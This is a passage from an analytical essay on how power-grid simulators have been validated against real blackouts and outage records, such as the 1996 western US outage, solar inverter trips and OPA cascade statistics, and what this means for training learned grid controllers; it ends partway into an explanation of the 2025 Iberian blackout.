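To replay a disturbance, engineers first set up the simulator with the lines and plants that were in service just before the event, each plant's output and customers' demand. They often have to piece this information together from several sources. For one routine replay, WECC, the organisation responsible for reliability in the western North American grid, started from a planning case for a light-load summer day whose total load was fairly close to the actual figure, and took most of the generation levels from a second model. Engineers next run the recorded sequence, opening each line and tripping each generator at the second it did so in the real event. They then compare the simulated voltage, frequency and power flow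 with the recordings. Where these differ, planners adjust the model and run it again, according to NASPI's *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013), a summary from an industry forum on high-speed grid measurement.

The imposed events are inputs to the simulation. If a faulty relay tripped a generator, for example, the engineers trip the same generator in the simulator. A good match with the recording is therefore evidence about the simulated response of the rest of the grid, but not about whether the simulator would have predicted the trip.

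### The outage of 10 August 1996

Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) published the best-known replay in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that runs much of the transmission in the Pacific Northwest. NASPI (2026) still lists the paper as "a must read".

That Saturday was very hot, and large amounts of power were flowing south from Canada and the upper Columbia River to California. Most of it travelled on the alternating-current lines of the California–Oregon Intertie and a direct-current line of about 1,360 kilometres to Los Angeles. Hydro units on the lower Columbia help hold up the voltage near the start of both routes, but few were running, partly because of programmes to restore fish stocks. Two 500-kilovolt lines were already out of service, and maintenance on a transformer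 had weakened voltage support at the Keeler substation.

At 15:42:37 the Allston–Keeler line, carrying 1,300 MW, sagged close to a tree and tripped. Its power moved to other lines and loaded some of the smaller ones to 115 per cent of their thermal ratings. About five minutes later a relay failure tripped one of these, and another sagged into a tree. At about the same time, malfunctioning protection equipment at the McNary power station tripped thirteen generating units one after another.

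Power then began to swing between north and south about once every four seconds. Automatic generation control raised output to replace the generation lost at McNary, but mostly at plants on the upper Columbia, which put more load on the stressed lines. As voltages fell, the converters of the direct-current line reached their limits, and its power began to swing as well. At 15:48:52 the lines of the California–Oregon Intertie tripped. The western grid broke into four islands and lost 30,390 MW of load, affecting 7.49 million customers.

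Engineers describe such swings by their damping ratio ζ. Each swing is exp(−2πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) times as large as the one before, so the swings grow when ζ is negative. In the recordings, damping began near zero, fell to −2.66 per cent and ended at −7.62 per cent. By the formula, each swing was 18 per cent larger than the last in the middle stage and 62 per cent larger at the end.

Kosterev and colleagues first replayed the events with the standard database that western utilities used for their studies. The simulated grid was stable and well damped. Its voltages did not decay, the direct-current line carried steady power, and the frequency dip after the McNary trips was only 60 per cent of the real one. Engineers at the consultancy Powertech Labs, commenting on the paper, put damping in the standard model at 8.1 per cent, which would make each swing about 40 per cent smaller than the one before.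 Engineers who used this database to test the same sequence of losses would have concluded that the grid could safely withstand it.

### Five changes to the model

The first change was to the model of the direct-current line. The database represented the line as a simple link with two terminals, but the real line had two sets of converters at each end, with different controls. BPA built a model with all four sets, and it reproduced the shift from steady power to swings. In another printed comment, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory explained why such a model had not been a priority. Engineers had worried about the converters switching modes for as long as the line had existed, but in many earlier studies, changes to the line's controls had made little difference to damping. The line's behaviour started to matter only when voltages fell far enough for the converters to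 reach their limits. This is good evidence for the argument's third premise, that couplings absent from the model become active in extreme states.

The second change added automatic generation control at three large hydro plants. Dynamic simulations usually leave it out, but this disturbance lasted long enough for it to act. The third disabled the simulated governors of large steam turbines. In the database, these plants raised their output promptly when frequency fell, but the boilers at some of them take minutes to respond. This correction brought the simulated frequency dip very close to the recorded one.

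The fourth change added the voltage controls of plants near the lower Columbia, some of which had limited their reactive power just when the grid needed it. At one of these plants, an operator had reduced the reactive output. The engineers entered this reduction in the simulation as a fixed setting because they knew from the record that it had happened.

Even then, the simulated swings died away faster than the real ones, so the engineers made a last change, to the model of customers' load. The original model assumed that the load drew a constant current at any voltage. They replaced it with a mixture that included induction motors, to represent air conditioners in the cities and irrigation pumps in the countryside.

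| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated after the five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillations begin | 0.266 Hz, about 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After plants raise output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

These figures imply that in the last stage the real swings doubled in size about every 7 seconds and the simulated ones about every 8. That is a very good match for a sequence that the standard database had shown as stable.

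### What a match after tuning proves

The match shows that the five changes together can produce the recorded behaviour, but not that they are the only explanation. The Powertech engineers explained it differently. They obtained the growing oscillations without any motor models, mainly by increasing the share of load that draws constant power. They thought the grid had become prone to growing oscillations from even small disturbances, and that the direct-current line and automatic generation control were secondary. In their simulation, retuning the stabilisers at just three plants in southern California eliminated the problem. Adding a capacitor at the John Day substation improved damping only from −3.2 to −2.7 per cent.

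Kosterev and colleagues replied that the outage was broader than that, and that voltage collapse would probably have broken up the grid even without growing oscillations. In their own simulations, capacitors at John Day and two other sites would have prevented the outage. They objected that Powertech had chosen its load model to create negative damping, without regard to what customers were running, and had changed a converter setting from 5 to 9 degrees with no physical basis. They warned that a model may match one set of conditions well and others badly.

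BPA's version is more convincing because most of its changes rest on facts about the equipment that anyone could check independently of the oscillation. Hauer added that a western working group had reported nearly all of these modelling problems years earlier. The load change has weaker support. The engineers made it because the simulation still disagreed with the recording, although motors were a reasonable guess on a hot day.

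A controller trained on Powertech's model would probably learn to rely on the southern stabilisers, and one trained on BPA's to rely on voltage support near the Columbia. The recording cannot show which would have saved the grid, because nobody tried either that day. All replays have this limit, because they test the simulator's response to the actions that people and equipment took, and a new controller's value depends on different actions.

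The 1996 replay, the most famous validation of a simulator against a blackout, also stops before the cascade. It covers about a minute and a half, up to the loss of the California–Oregon Intertie, so it tests whether the simulator reproduces how the grid became unstable but not how it collapsed. Kosterev and colleagues place the cascade outside the scope of their work, though they write that the later events greatly increased the cost of the break-up, because a scheme for splitting the grid in a controlled way was out of service and generators in the southern electrical islands tripped unnecessarily.

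### The oscillation of 4 August 2000

The corrected models can be checked against a second event, another slow oscillation that spread through the western grid on 4 August 2000. Electric Power Group (2012), a company that makes grid-monitoring software, attributes it to high system stress. Alberta separated from the rest of the grid. The planners' simulation again showed swings that soon died away, but NASPI reports that the real ones lasted much longer.

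This was not a fair test of the 1996 corrections, because utilities had not fully adopted them. Kosterev, Wen and colleagues (2015) report in *Development and Implementation of Composite Load Model in WECC* that most of the industry still modelled load as drawing constant current. The western utilities did not adopt an interim model, in which induction motors made up 20 per cent of load, until early 2002, after both events. They used the same percentage everywhere and in every season, which *Composite Load Model Development* calls the only practical option at the time. Pereira, Kosterev and colleagues (2002) say in *An interim dynamic induction motor model for stability studies in the WSCC* that they designed it mainly for highly stressed north-to-south flows at summer peaks, which were the conditions of August 1996.

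Its successor, the composite load model, was based on much better evidence. Engineers tested air conditioners, refrigerators, fans and pumps in laboratories and estimated what customers run in each of 12 climate zones, by season and hour. WECC's *Composite Load Model Phase 1 Implementation Update* (2012) reports mixed results overall, but describes the reproduction of the August 2000 oscillation as a clear success. It also reports that federal investigators used the model to simulate all 11 minutes of the Pacific Southwest outage of September 2011, so replays need not stop as early as the replay of the 1996 disturbance did.

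The match with August 2000 is stronger evidence than the 1996 match, since many of the model's values came from appliances rather than from the oscillation. It is still weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance would be, because the modellers had the recording throughout, the model has more than 120 parameters, and the event was another north–south swing like the ones that had prompted the work.

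Events in which home air conditioners stall were harder to model. When a fault briefly lowers the voltage, the air conditioners' motors can stall, and the stalled motors keep the voltage low. Utilities had recorded this since the 1980s. The first version of the composite model exaggerated the problem, and WECC's initial release assumed that no air conditioner stalls. Later tests showed that stalling depends partly on where in the voltage wave the fault begins, a detail that grid-wide dynamic simulators do not represent. NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2013), a set of slides by Kosterev, concludes that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events, but that such models predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

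Damping, which determines whether the grid survives a large swing, has also been harder to model than frequency. WECC's *Modes of Inter Area Oscillations* (2013) describes its models as capturing the frequencies of the large swings reasonably well and their damping less accurately, though with marked improvement.

### Solar plants that switched themselves off

More recent surprises have come from inverter-based resources, the solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. Software controls how these plants respond to a fault, and the response can take a few thousandths of a second.

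On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused fifteen faults on transmission lines. In the worst case, protection correctly cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds and the fault itself disconnected no solar plant, but 1,178 MW of solar generation was still lost. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, attributes about 700 MW of this loss to inverters that misread the frequency. The fault had distorted the voltage wave, and their software calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, although the western grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Another 450 MW or so was lost because many inverters pause whenever voltage drops below 90 per cent of normal. About 100 MW tripped on overcurrent protection, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet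 found.

Inverter manufacturers made the problem worse by misreading a table in NERC's standard. The table listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 hertz and below, which they took as an instruction to trip at once, so they set their inverters to trip within 10 milliseconds. To find the fault, they played recordings of the voltage wave into their own inverters, using real hardware instead of a model. One type of inverter did calculate a frequency close to 57 hertz, and its manufacturer agreed to add a five-second delay. By May 2017 the local utility and grid operator had identified eleven such losses of solar power.

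Texas had a similar event on 9 May 2021. A surge arrester failed at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, and protection cleared the fault within three cycles, or 50 milliseconds. The grid lost 1,340 MW of generation, including 192 MW from the gas plant and 1,112 MW from solar plants up to 200 miles away. A larger loss of solar power occurred near Odessa in June 2022.

NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) examines whether simulators could have shown any of this. Most grid-wide studies use positive-sequence models, which treat the three phases of the alternating current as balanced and follow average values rather than the wave. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model follows the wave in each phase, in much smaller time steps. NERC lists nine causes of solar tripping from this and earlier events. EMT simulation can accurately represent eight of them, while positive-sequence simulation can accurately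 represent one. The misread frequency during the Blue Cut fire is one that only an EMT model can show.

The better type of simulator did not help in practice either. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had EMT models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants but had not validated them. When ERCOT ran quality tests on the available models of both types, they did not reproduce the tripping at several plants. The models seemed to lack the inverters' protective settings, many of which were fixed in the manufacturers' code.

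ERCOT had also run studies that included faults of the kind that occurred on 9 May, but none had shown the loss of solar power that followed. The simulator wrongly showed the grid withstanding such faults, and repeating the same runs would have given the same result.

NERC recommended that ERCOT replay the event with an EMT model of the whole Texas grid, and acknowledged that this would be a significant undertaking. EMT models require so much computation that developers have a strong incentive to train learned controllers in faster simulators, which leave out most of the known causes of tripping.

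### Alerts and standards

NERC issued alerts to plant owners in 2017 and 2018 and published guidelines in the following years. By 2021 it found that most owners and operators of the affected plants knew of the guidelines but were not following them. Its standard on voltage and frequency settings required documentation but not performance, so plants with the required documents kept tripping. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) describes further losses at solar plants in Utah, and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four events between March and June 2024. The largest of the four removed 1,046 MW after a normally cleared fault.

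The rules have since become stricter. In October 2023 FERC, the US energy regulator, ordered NERC to write binding standards for the modelling and performance of inverter-based resources, in stages through November 2026. In May 2025 NERC issued a highest-level alert on the same subject. Older standards, MOD-026 and MOD-027, already required owners to verify their models of generator controls, and MOD-033 requires planners to compare models of the whole system with its actual behaviour. NERC's *IBR Modeling Update* describes MOD-026 and MOD-027 as under significant revision and calls for models to match the equipment actually installed. This is sensible, but a plant can meet that requirement without its model having been checked against a severe disturbance.

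### The case for replays

Engineers found these errors through replays and then corrected many of them, which is a fair point in defense of simulation. After 1996, BPA and other western utilities began to check and correct their models this way systematically. They use phasor measurement units, or synchrophasors, which record voltage, current and frequency many times a second with a common time signal. Engineers feed the voltage and frequency recorded at a plant's connection point into a model of that plant, and check whether the model produces the same real and reactive power that the plant delivered.

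*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in BPA's experience, 60 to 70 per cent of the models that plant owners supplied did not accurately predict how the plants behaved in real disturbances. Replaying recorded disturbances can also reveal faults in the plants themselves. In 2009 the generators at Grand Coulee responded differently from their model, so engineers suspected a failed stabiliser, which the plant operator confirmed.

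One case comes close to an independent test of the model, which tuning usually prevents. BPA built a model of the 1,100 MW Columbia nuclear plant from four disturbances, then checked it against ten later ones. BPA recalibrated the model along the way, so the ten are not entirely independent, but they are far better evidence than a match to a single event. The plant also avoided a shutdown for testing, which would have cost between $100,000 and $700,000 in revenue.

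Replays are now routine. By 2014 BPA had recorders at 15 power plants with a combined capacity of more than 20,000 MW, and WECC was studying every major disturbance. When Arizona lost 1,700 MW of generation on 4 July 2012, the existing model of the western grid did not closely predict the frequency. Recalibrating the governor data improved the match. NASPI says that recordings allow engineers to check a plant's model up to ten times a year, compared with once every ten years under the NERC standards of the time.

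This is a strong case for the models of individual plants but a weaker one for the model of the whole grid, because a plant-level replay supplies the correct voltage and frequency from the recording. In a full simulation, an error at one plant changes the voltage at the next, so that plant's response is wrong too. NASPI's workshop summary notes that a grid in a disturbance may behave differently from the sum of its parts, and that modelling of whole systems is less advanced.

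### Few events, and mostly mild ones

Routine disturbances are also much milder than the ones that matter most here. WECC's *Model Validation Studies for Pacific Northwest RAS Event* (2014) covers an event in which a major line was lost while its twin was out for construction, and an automatic scheme then disconnected 2,563 MW of generation, as designed. Before another event it replayed, WECC rated the risk of poor damping as low and measured damping of the main north–south swing at 10.4 per cent. Hauer's figure for August 1996, after the Allston–Keeler line tripped, was 3.5 per cent. Many successful replays at 10 per cent damping validate a model well for similar conditions, but may not validate it at 3.5 per cent, let alone at negative damping.

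The published replays do not provide an error rate. Engineers study some disturbances because the simulator failed to predict them, so counting the failures in 1996, 2000 and 2021 would exaggerate how often simulators are wrong. If every routine event were included, the rate would be too low for extreme states. Comparing simulated cascades with long outage records avoids part of this problem but gives much less detail about any one event.

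Results also become outdated. As customers buy new appliances and owners change their plants' settings, small discrepancies accumulate and can make a once-accurate model inaccurate. Suitable disturbances are rare, and it may be a long time before one affects a newly built type of plant.

Few outsiders can repeat the work, because a full replay requires the network model, the relay settings and the recordings, which belong to different companies. Replaying the behavior of inverters also requires the manufacturers' control code. Even ERCOT, which can require plant owners to supply models, found that some owners could not easily get acceptable validation from the manufacturers. A developer training a controller outside a utility would usually have to rely on someone else's statement that the model matched the recorded disturbance.

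More recorders will reduce some of these problems, but they cannot record a failure that hasn't happened yet. Western engineers added the direct-current line's controls to the model after August 1996 and put motors in the standard load model after August 2000. Engineers discovered only after the Blue Cut fire how solar inverters could misread frequency. The 1996 replay tested the simulator on falling voltage, but in the Iberian blackout of April 2025 the voltage rose too high.

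## Comparing simulated cascades with outage records and with each other

A replay tests a simulator on one disturbance, often one that engineers chose because something had gone wrong. Utilities also log the time and place of every line trip, and over a decade or more these logs record thousands of cascades. Researchers use them to check whether simulated cascades resemble real ones in general. Where the records are insufficient, they compare simulators with each other.

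### Why an exact match is too strict a test

A relay either trips or does not, so a tiny difference in current near its trip threshold can make two simulations of the same cascade diverge. If a cascade has ten relays this close to tripping, and two good simulators have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they will produce the same sequence only about 35 per cent of the time.

Real grids can also respond differently on successive days under very similar conditions, as Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2016) note in *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools*, a review for a working group of the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers. They consider it usually too strict to require that a simulation match a real blackout exactly. An exact match typically requires tuning, as in the 1996 replay, and it is unclear whether such tuning helps in simulating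 other cascades.

The review describes two alternatives. Experienced engineers can judge whether a simulated cascade is plausible, or researchers can simulate many cascades and compare their statistics with outage records. The usual statistics are blackout size, the number of further outages each outage leads to (propagation) and the distance from one outage to the next. Bialek and colleagues add that the quantities compared should correspond to the conclusions people will draw from the tool, which is a demanding condition for anyone testing a controller.

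They also acknowledge that the field is immature. Adding mechanisms to a simulator does not necessarily make it more trustworthy, because for each one the modeller has to assume how the grid will react to "extreme, rarely observed operating conditions". Operators are particularly hard to model, since they can stop a cascade or, if they misread the situation, let it spread. Engineers broadly agree on how much detail a given question needs in ordinary power-flow studies, but they have no such consensus for cascades. Nobody knows the relative importance of most of the mechanisms, and modelling all of them in detail would take too much computation. This assessment, from people who build and use these tools, supports the second premise of the argument, that simulators have been checked least in extreme states.

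### How outages really spread

BPA, the transmission operator in the Pacific Northwest, publishes its line outages. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2016), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, analysed 14 years of these records, including 10,942 automatic outages. They grouped the automatic outages by timing alone. A gap of an hour or more starts a new cascade, and within a cascade a gap of more than a minute starts a new wave. This gives 6,687 cascades, of which 84 per cent end with the first wave. They deliberately counted these short cascades, because in most of them the grid coped.

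To see how much of the pattern could be coincidence, the researchers also gave the same outages random times and sorted them again.

| Wave | Recorded outages | Outages per outage in the previous wave | Outages after randomising the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,911 | – | 9,975 |
| 2 | 1,347 | 0.17 | 841 |
| 3 | 497 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 4 | 272 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 5 | 170 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 114 | 0.67 | 0 |

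Each recorded outage led to 0.28 more on average, compared with 0.08 when outage times were random. An outage in the fifth wave was almost four times as likely to lead to another as an outage in the first. By the eleventh wave, only 40 outages remain from 14 years of records. A controller that has to stop a cascade in its later stages would therefore be working when outages spread most readily, with the fewest records of how they do so.

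Outages in successive waves were often far apart. In 23 per cent of steps from one wave to the next, the same line tripped again. The next outage was on a neighbouring line in 17 per cent of steps and further away in the other 60 per cent. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles of line, and an eighth covered more than 400.

### Models that the records reject

These distances are evidence against models in which a cascade spreads like an infection from each line to its neighbours. The loss of a line can overload another hundreds of miles away. Fitzmaurice, Cotilla-Sanchez and Hines (2012) compared a contagion model of this kind with a dynamic simulator and a quasi-steady-state simulator, which steps from one settled state to the next. The two electrical simulators largely agreed with each other, but the contagion model's results differed significantly from theirs.

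The records are also inconsistent with the assumption that lines fail independently. In 8.4 per cent of BPA's cascades, the first wave consisted of two outages. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, calculate that independent failures would produce such pairs in at most 0.2 per cent of cases. In 55 per cent of the real pairs, the two lines met at one bus, probably in many cases because a substation fault disconnected both. When the researchers drew pairs at random, weighting each line by how often it fails, only 2 per cent met at a bus.

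Random N-2 contingencies are therefore mostly pairs of outages that seldom occur together. A good test still needs them alongside pairs of connected lines, because 25 per cent of cascades continued when the first outages were on lines in separate parts of the network, compared with 16 per cent when the lines were connected.

### Storms

Weather played a part in only 21 per cent of the cascades, but those grew larger. Each outage in a weather-related cascade led to 0.55 more on average, compared with 0.13 in other cascades, and 2.8 per cent of weather-related cascades exceeded ten outages, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. Dobson and colleagues also matched the outages to official storm records and estimated that the average line failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 times a year otherwise.

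The data cannot show that storms make the grid itself more fragile, so that each loss puts more strain on what is left. Sorting by time puts two line outages in the same cascade whether losing the first line overloaded the second or the wind brought down both. In fair weather, such coincidences make up a small share of the later outages, about 6 per cent over the whole record. In a storm the share could be much larger, and Dobson and colleagues say that new methods are needed to separate coincidences from outages caused by earlier ones.

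A controller that sheds load early will prevent many of the later outages if overloads cause them, but if the wind causes them, it will disconnect customers and the lines will still come down. Two simulators could each reproduce the figure of 0.55, one through overloads and the other through wind, and a controller trained in the first would learn to shed load far more readily than one trained in the second.

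### A few large blackouts

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, studied reports from 1984 to 2006. Over a wide range of sizes, the chance that a blackout exceeds x megawatts falls roughly as

P(size > x) ∝ x^(−α),

and in the western grid α is 0.98, give or take 0.10. With α close to 1, a blackout ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. If the probability fell exponentially instead, the largest blackouts would be too unlikely ever to occur in practice.

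Large blackouts also last longer, and Carreras and colleagues estimate, as a rough approximation, that the cost grows as size to the power 1.5. The risk (probability times cost) from blackouts between s and 10s megawatts is then proportional to

∫ x^1.5 · x^(−2) dx ∝ √s,

so each tenfold step up in size carries about 3.2 times as much risk as the step below it. In the actual data the contrast is sharper. Western blackouts above 1,000 MW carried nearly 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost grows only in proportion to size, the ratio falls to a little under 3.

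Very few events determine these figures. The western record contains 111 blackouts above 100 MW in 22 years. Blackouts above 10,000 MW come about once in 11 years, so the record contains about two. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid raised the estimated risk from large blackouts by a factor of between two and five. The estimated average size is about 1,500 MW, with a standard deviation of 4,500 MW. With 111 blackouts, the standard error of that average is 4,500/√111, or about 430 MW, which is more than a quarter of the average.

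Bialek and colleagues do not consider a simulator valid for long cascades unless it can at least roughly reproduce the heavy tail. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the tail is estimated from a handful of blackouts and quite different simulators can match it.

### OPA and the western records

OPA, named after the three institutions that developed it, is among the simulators with the most thorough statistical checks. In its very simple model of a cascade, every line has a small probability p₀ of tripping on each simulated day. The program then adjusts the generators using the DC approximation, shedding load only where necessary. Any line that reaches its limit trips with probability p₁, and the process repeats until no more lines trip. Between cascades, demand grows by about 2 per cent a year, and the program raises the limits of lines involved in a blackout to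 represent engineers reinforcing them.

Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019), in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, compared this simulator with western records at three levels of detail. On a 1,553-bus network, they searched for parameter values that reproduced the data and found several sets. For a 2,504-bus network, they did not repeat the search but kept p₀ and p₁ inversely proportional to the number of lines. Both versions closely matched the distribution of blackout sizes and the number of lines lost, and satisfactorily matched propagation over the first 20 waves.

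On the full 19,402 buses the same rule failed "fairly badly". The detailed network has many branches that end in a few substations, and these branches contain 56 per cent of its lines, compared with 11 per cent in the smallest network. Losing a line in a branch always cuts off everything beyond it, so OPA reinforces such lines too often. The researchers therefore reduced p₁ tenfold on those lines, and after 50 days of computation the match was very good again. But they chose the size of the reduction to fit the records, so the final match is mostly a result of calibration.

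The values of p₁ vary so much between networks that the fit is weak evidence of how any particular line behaves. In the smallest network, an overloaded line has a 3 per cent chance of tripping at each step. In the largest, which represents the same western grid, the chance is 0.3 per cent, and in the branches 0.03 per cent. Carreras and colleagues call p₁ a poorly determined physical parameter, not an arbitrary one, and a rough value may be good enough for estimating blackout risk over decades. But a controller trained to relieve overloads would learn to act very differently if the chance were 3 per cent than if it were 0.03 per cent.

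The data have limits too. The line outages came from one utility, which the researchers had to treat as typical of the whole West.

Dobson and colleagues ran a fairer test, using a statistic that nobody had tuned OPA to match. They measured how far each simulated outage in the 1,553-bus version was from the one before. OPA reproduced the long jumps well, but it produced too few outages one or two buses away and too many four or five buses away. They suggest that OPA leaves out some failures of protection equipment and parallel lines, which tend to occur near the previous outage. An earlier check of the same version also found good agreement on most statistics, except propagation in the later stages of a cascade.

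The simulator now has a setting for the chance that bad weather takes out another line at each step. Dobson and colleagues set it to 0.0002 because that value reproduced the recorded cascades, and proposed estimating it directly from data in future. The new version also matched propagation better than the old one. This is encouraging, but the comparison again used the same records that were used to choose the setting.

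### Comparing simulators with each other

Statistics from outage records cannot show whether a simulator would trip the right lines after a given contingency, so researchers also compare simulators case by case. If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even if they agree.

One such comparison tested PRACTICE, a tool for estimating the risk of cascades during operation, against a detailed dynamic model of the Italian high-voltage grid of the early 2000s. Bialek and colleagues report that the comparison covered many single and multiple contingencies, at the daytime peak and at night. The outages in the two simulations matched well early in the cascades, when lines overloaded fairly slowly, but not later, when other mechanisms took over.

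Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, ran several widely used quasi-steady-state tools on one artificial network, the RTS-96. They compared the expected loss of demand, the distributions of lost demand and lost lines, and the lines that each tool ranked as critical. The tools shared some trends but differed enough that an engineer's choice of tool could change the recommendations. Some tripped far more lines than others. Cotilla-Sanchez (2024) compares newer results with these in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, and finds it hard to interpret a simulation that keeps running after it has tripped 100 of the network's 120 lines.

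Cotilla-Sanchez also compared a quasi-steady-state simulator with a dynamic one on the same network. He ran all 7,140 possible pairs of line losses and an equal number of random triples. For each cascade he took the set A of later outages in one simulator and the set B in the other, and calculated

R = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of all the outages in either simulator that occurred in both. If one simulator trips lines 1, 2 and 3 and the other trips lines 2, 3 and 4, R is 0.5. Averaged over 26 cascades that began with two losses, R was 0.56. Over 77 that began with three, it was 0.17, and over all 103 it was 0.27.

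This agreement is low for two programs that share much of their code and that he had deliberately set up to behave alike, with similar overload relays. It also fell as the initial damage grew, which is a problem for anyone relying on simulators in extreme states. The overall statistics agreed much better. The distributions of lines lost were very similar for medium-sized cascades, although the distributions of lost demand diverged for medium and large blackouts. Four of the five lines that tripped most often because of earlier losses were the same in both simulators.

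Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022), in *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, found a similar pattern on a 200-bus artificial grid and traced part of it to how each simulator trips overloaded lines. Their quasi-steady-state simulator trips them all at once, while the dynamic one trips the most heavily loaded first, which gives other controls a chance to relieve the rest. The quasi-steady-state simulator therefore produced longer cascades, but it underestimated small losses of demand because it left out the frequency swings that trigger load shedding. A controller would learn different things about how much time it has to act depending on which simulator it was trained on.

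Differences between models can also grow as the grid comes under more stress. *Quantitative comparison of cascading failure models for risk-based decision making* compared two established models, OPA and the Manchester model, on a 24-bus network. Their results could differ significantly at high temperature and high demand, though they showed the same general trends and similar critical lines.

Dynamic simulators are more complete but slow. Dai and colleagues needed 14.8 hours on a desktop computer to simulate 1,000 contingencies on the 200-bus grid. At that rate, a million would take about 20 months. Lengthening the time step from 0.01 to 0.3 seconds cut the running time by 38 per cent, but it also lowered the estimated loss of demand by 17 per cent because the program missed some load shedding between steps. On a 2,000-bus grid, the estimated risk was still rising after 2,000 runs. Even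 this simulator left out voltage instability. Simpler simulators again have the advantage in computing time, but they have performed worst in the later stages of cascades.

### Newer simulators and learned substitutes

Recent work has concentrated on making simulations faster. *Efficient Simulation of Cascading Outages Using an Energy Function-Embedded Quasi-Steady-State Model*, by Guo, Su and colleagues, adds an energy function to a quasi-steady-state simulator. The function measures whether the generators will stay in step, so the simulator does not have to simulate every swing in full. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems Framework* (2026) uses a quick screening formula to find the most stressed lines, then calculates their flows with the DC approximation.

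The 2026 framework shows how loosely the field still uses the word "validated". Its published test used the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard textbook network, so both the simulator and the grid it simulated were models. Bialek and colleagues had recommended ten years earlier that studies include networks of hundreds or thousands of buses, because network size can change the results. The simulator also stops simulating a cascade when the network splits into islands, so it would miss costly later events like those of August 1996.

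Learned substitutes replace the simulator's calculations with a neural network trained on its output. A good substitute gives the same answers much faster, but it also reproduces the simulator's errors. GENCO's tests with up to 20 failed components, for example, checked whether its results obeyed the power-flow equations, not whether it correctly predicted which components would fail next.

BPA's outage records are public, so a developer could easily test a substitute on them. The substitute should reproduce the rise in propagation from wave to wave and the share of outages that jump past neighbouring lines, preferably without having been trained on either. Speed would be an advantage, since OPA needed 50 days to produce enough cascades on the largest western network.

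### Average risk and single actions

Defenders of these simulators can reply that planners don't need to predict individual cascades. A planner deciding whether to build a line wants to know how often large blackouts will occur with and without it, so it is sensible to match the distribution of blackout sizes. Planners can also rely on the agreement about critical lines. Cotilla-Sanchez suggests that measures aimed at the lines through which cascades spread would probably reduce risk whichever of his two simulators is more accurate.

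Simulators have also found real weaknesses. Bialek and colleagues describe a tool that was run on a model of the eastern North American grid with about 50,000 buses and some 31,000 multiple contingencies. It identified possible cascade starting points that the utilities had not known about. Engineers can examine each one separately, so the finding is useful even if the simulator gets the rest of the cascade wrong.

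This is a good defence of using simulators for planning, but not for evaluating a controller. Imagine two simulators that each produce 100 cascades, ten of them large, exactly as in the records. In the first, shedding load early in a certain city stops eight of the ten large cascades. In the second, the same action pushes the voltage too high and turns eight small cascades into large ones. As with replays, we cannot use the records to choose between the simulators, because nobody shed that load in any of the recorded cascades.

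Real simulators differ in much the same way. In those that Cotilla-Sanchez compared, medium-sized cascades took out similar numbers of lines, but mostly different ones. A controller has to choose which line to open or which customers to disconnect, so its success depends on which lines fail. Carreras and colleagues make a related distinction about OPA, which they developed. They state that its calculations, which describe a grid that evolves over decades, do not address the short-term risk of a fixed grid.

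A controller, too, needs to be right only on average, and one that prevents nine large blackouts and causes one could be well worth having. But its average performance depends on the effects of its own actions, and a match with past blackout sizes does not test those. The working group's rule is that the quantities compared should correspond to the conclusions, so the right comparison is between the simulated and real effects of an action. Utilities have some evidence of this kind from automatic schemes that disconnect generation when a major line is lost, but those schemes usually act within seconds of the first outage, long before the later waves in which the simulators diverge.

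## What blackout investigations found that studies had left out

After a large blackout, investigators work out what the emergency actions of operators and automatic schemes did. Their findings are a good test of the third premise, that couplings absent from the model become active under stress. The most useful cases are where a protective action worked as designed but still did harm through a path that earlier studies had left out. Either the simulator could not represent that path, or it could but nobody had simulated that scenario, which is much easier to fix.

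### Why a lightly loaded line raises voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Voltage rose too high, whereas most earlier voltage collapses began with low voltage.

A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Its conductors act as a capacitor, which produces it, while the magnetic field around them absorbs it. A surplus of reactive power raises voltage and a shortage lowers it. As Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains, the amount a line produces stays nearly constant, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. The net output is

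Q = BV² − 3XI²,

where V is the voltage between conductors, I is the current in each, and B and X are properties of the line. Suppose a 400-kilovolt line produces 60 megavars, the unit of reactive power, and has a reactance X of 30 ohms. When it carries 1,000 MW, it absorbs about 130 megavars more than it produces. At 200 MW it produces about 50 more than it absorbs.
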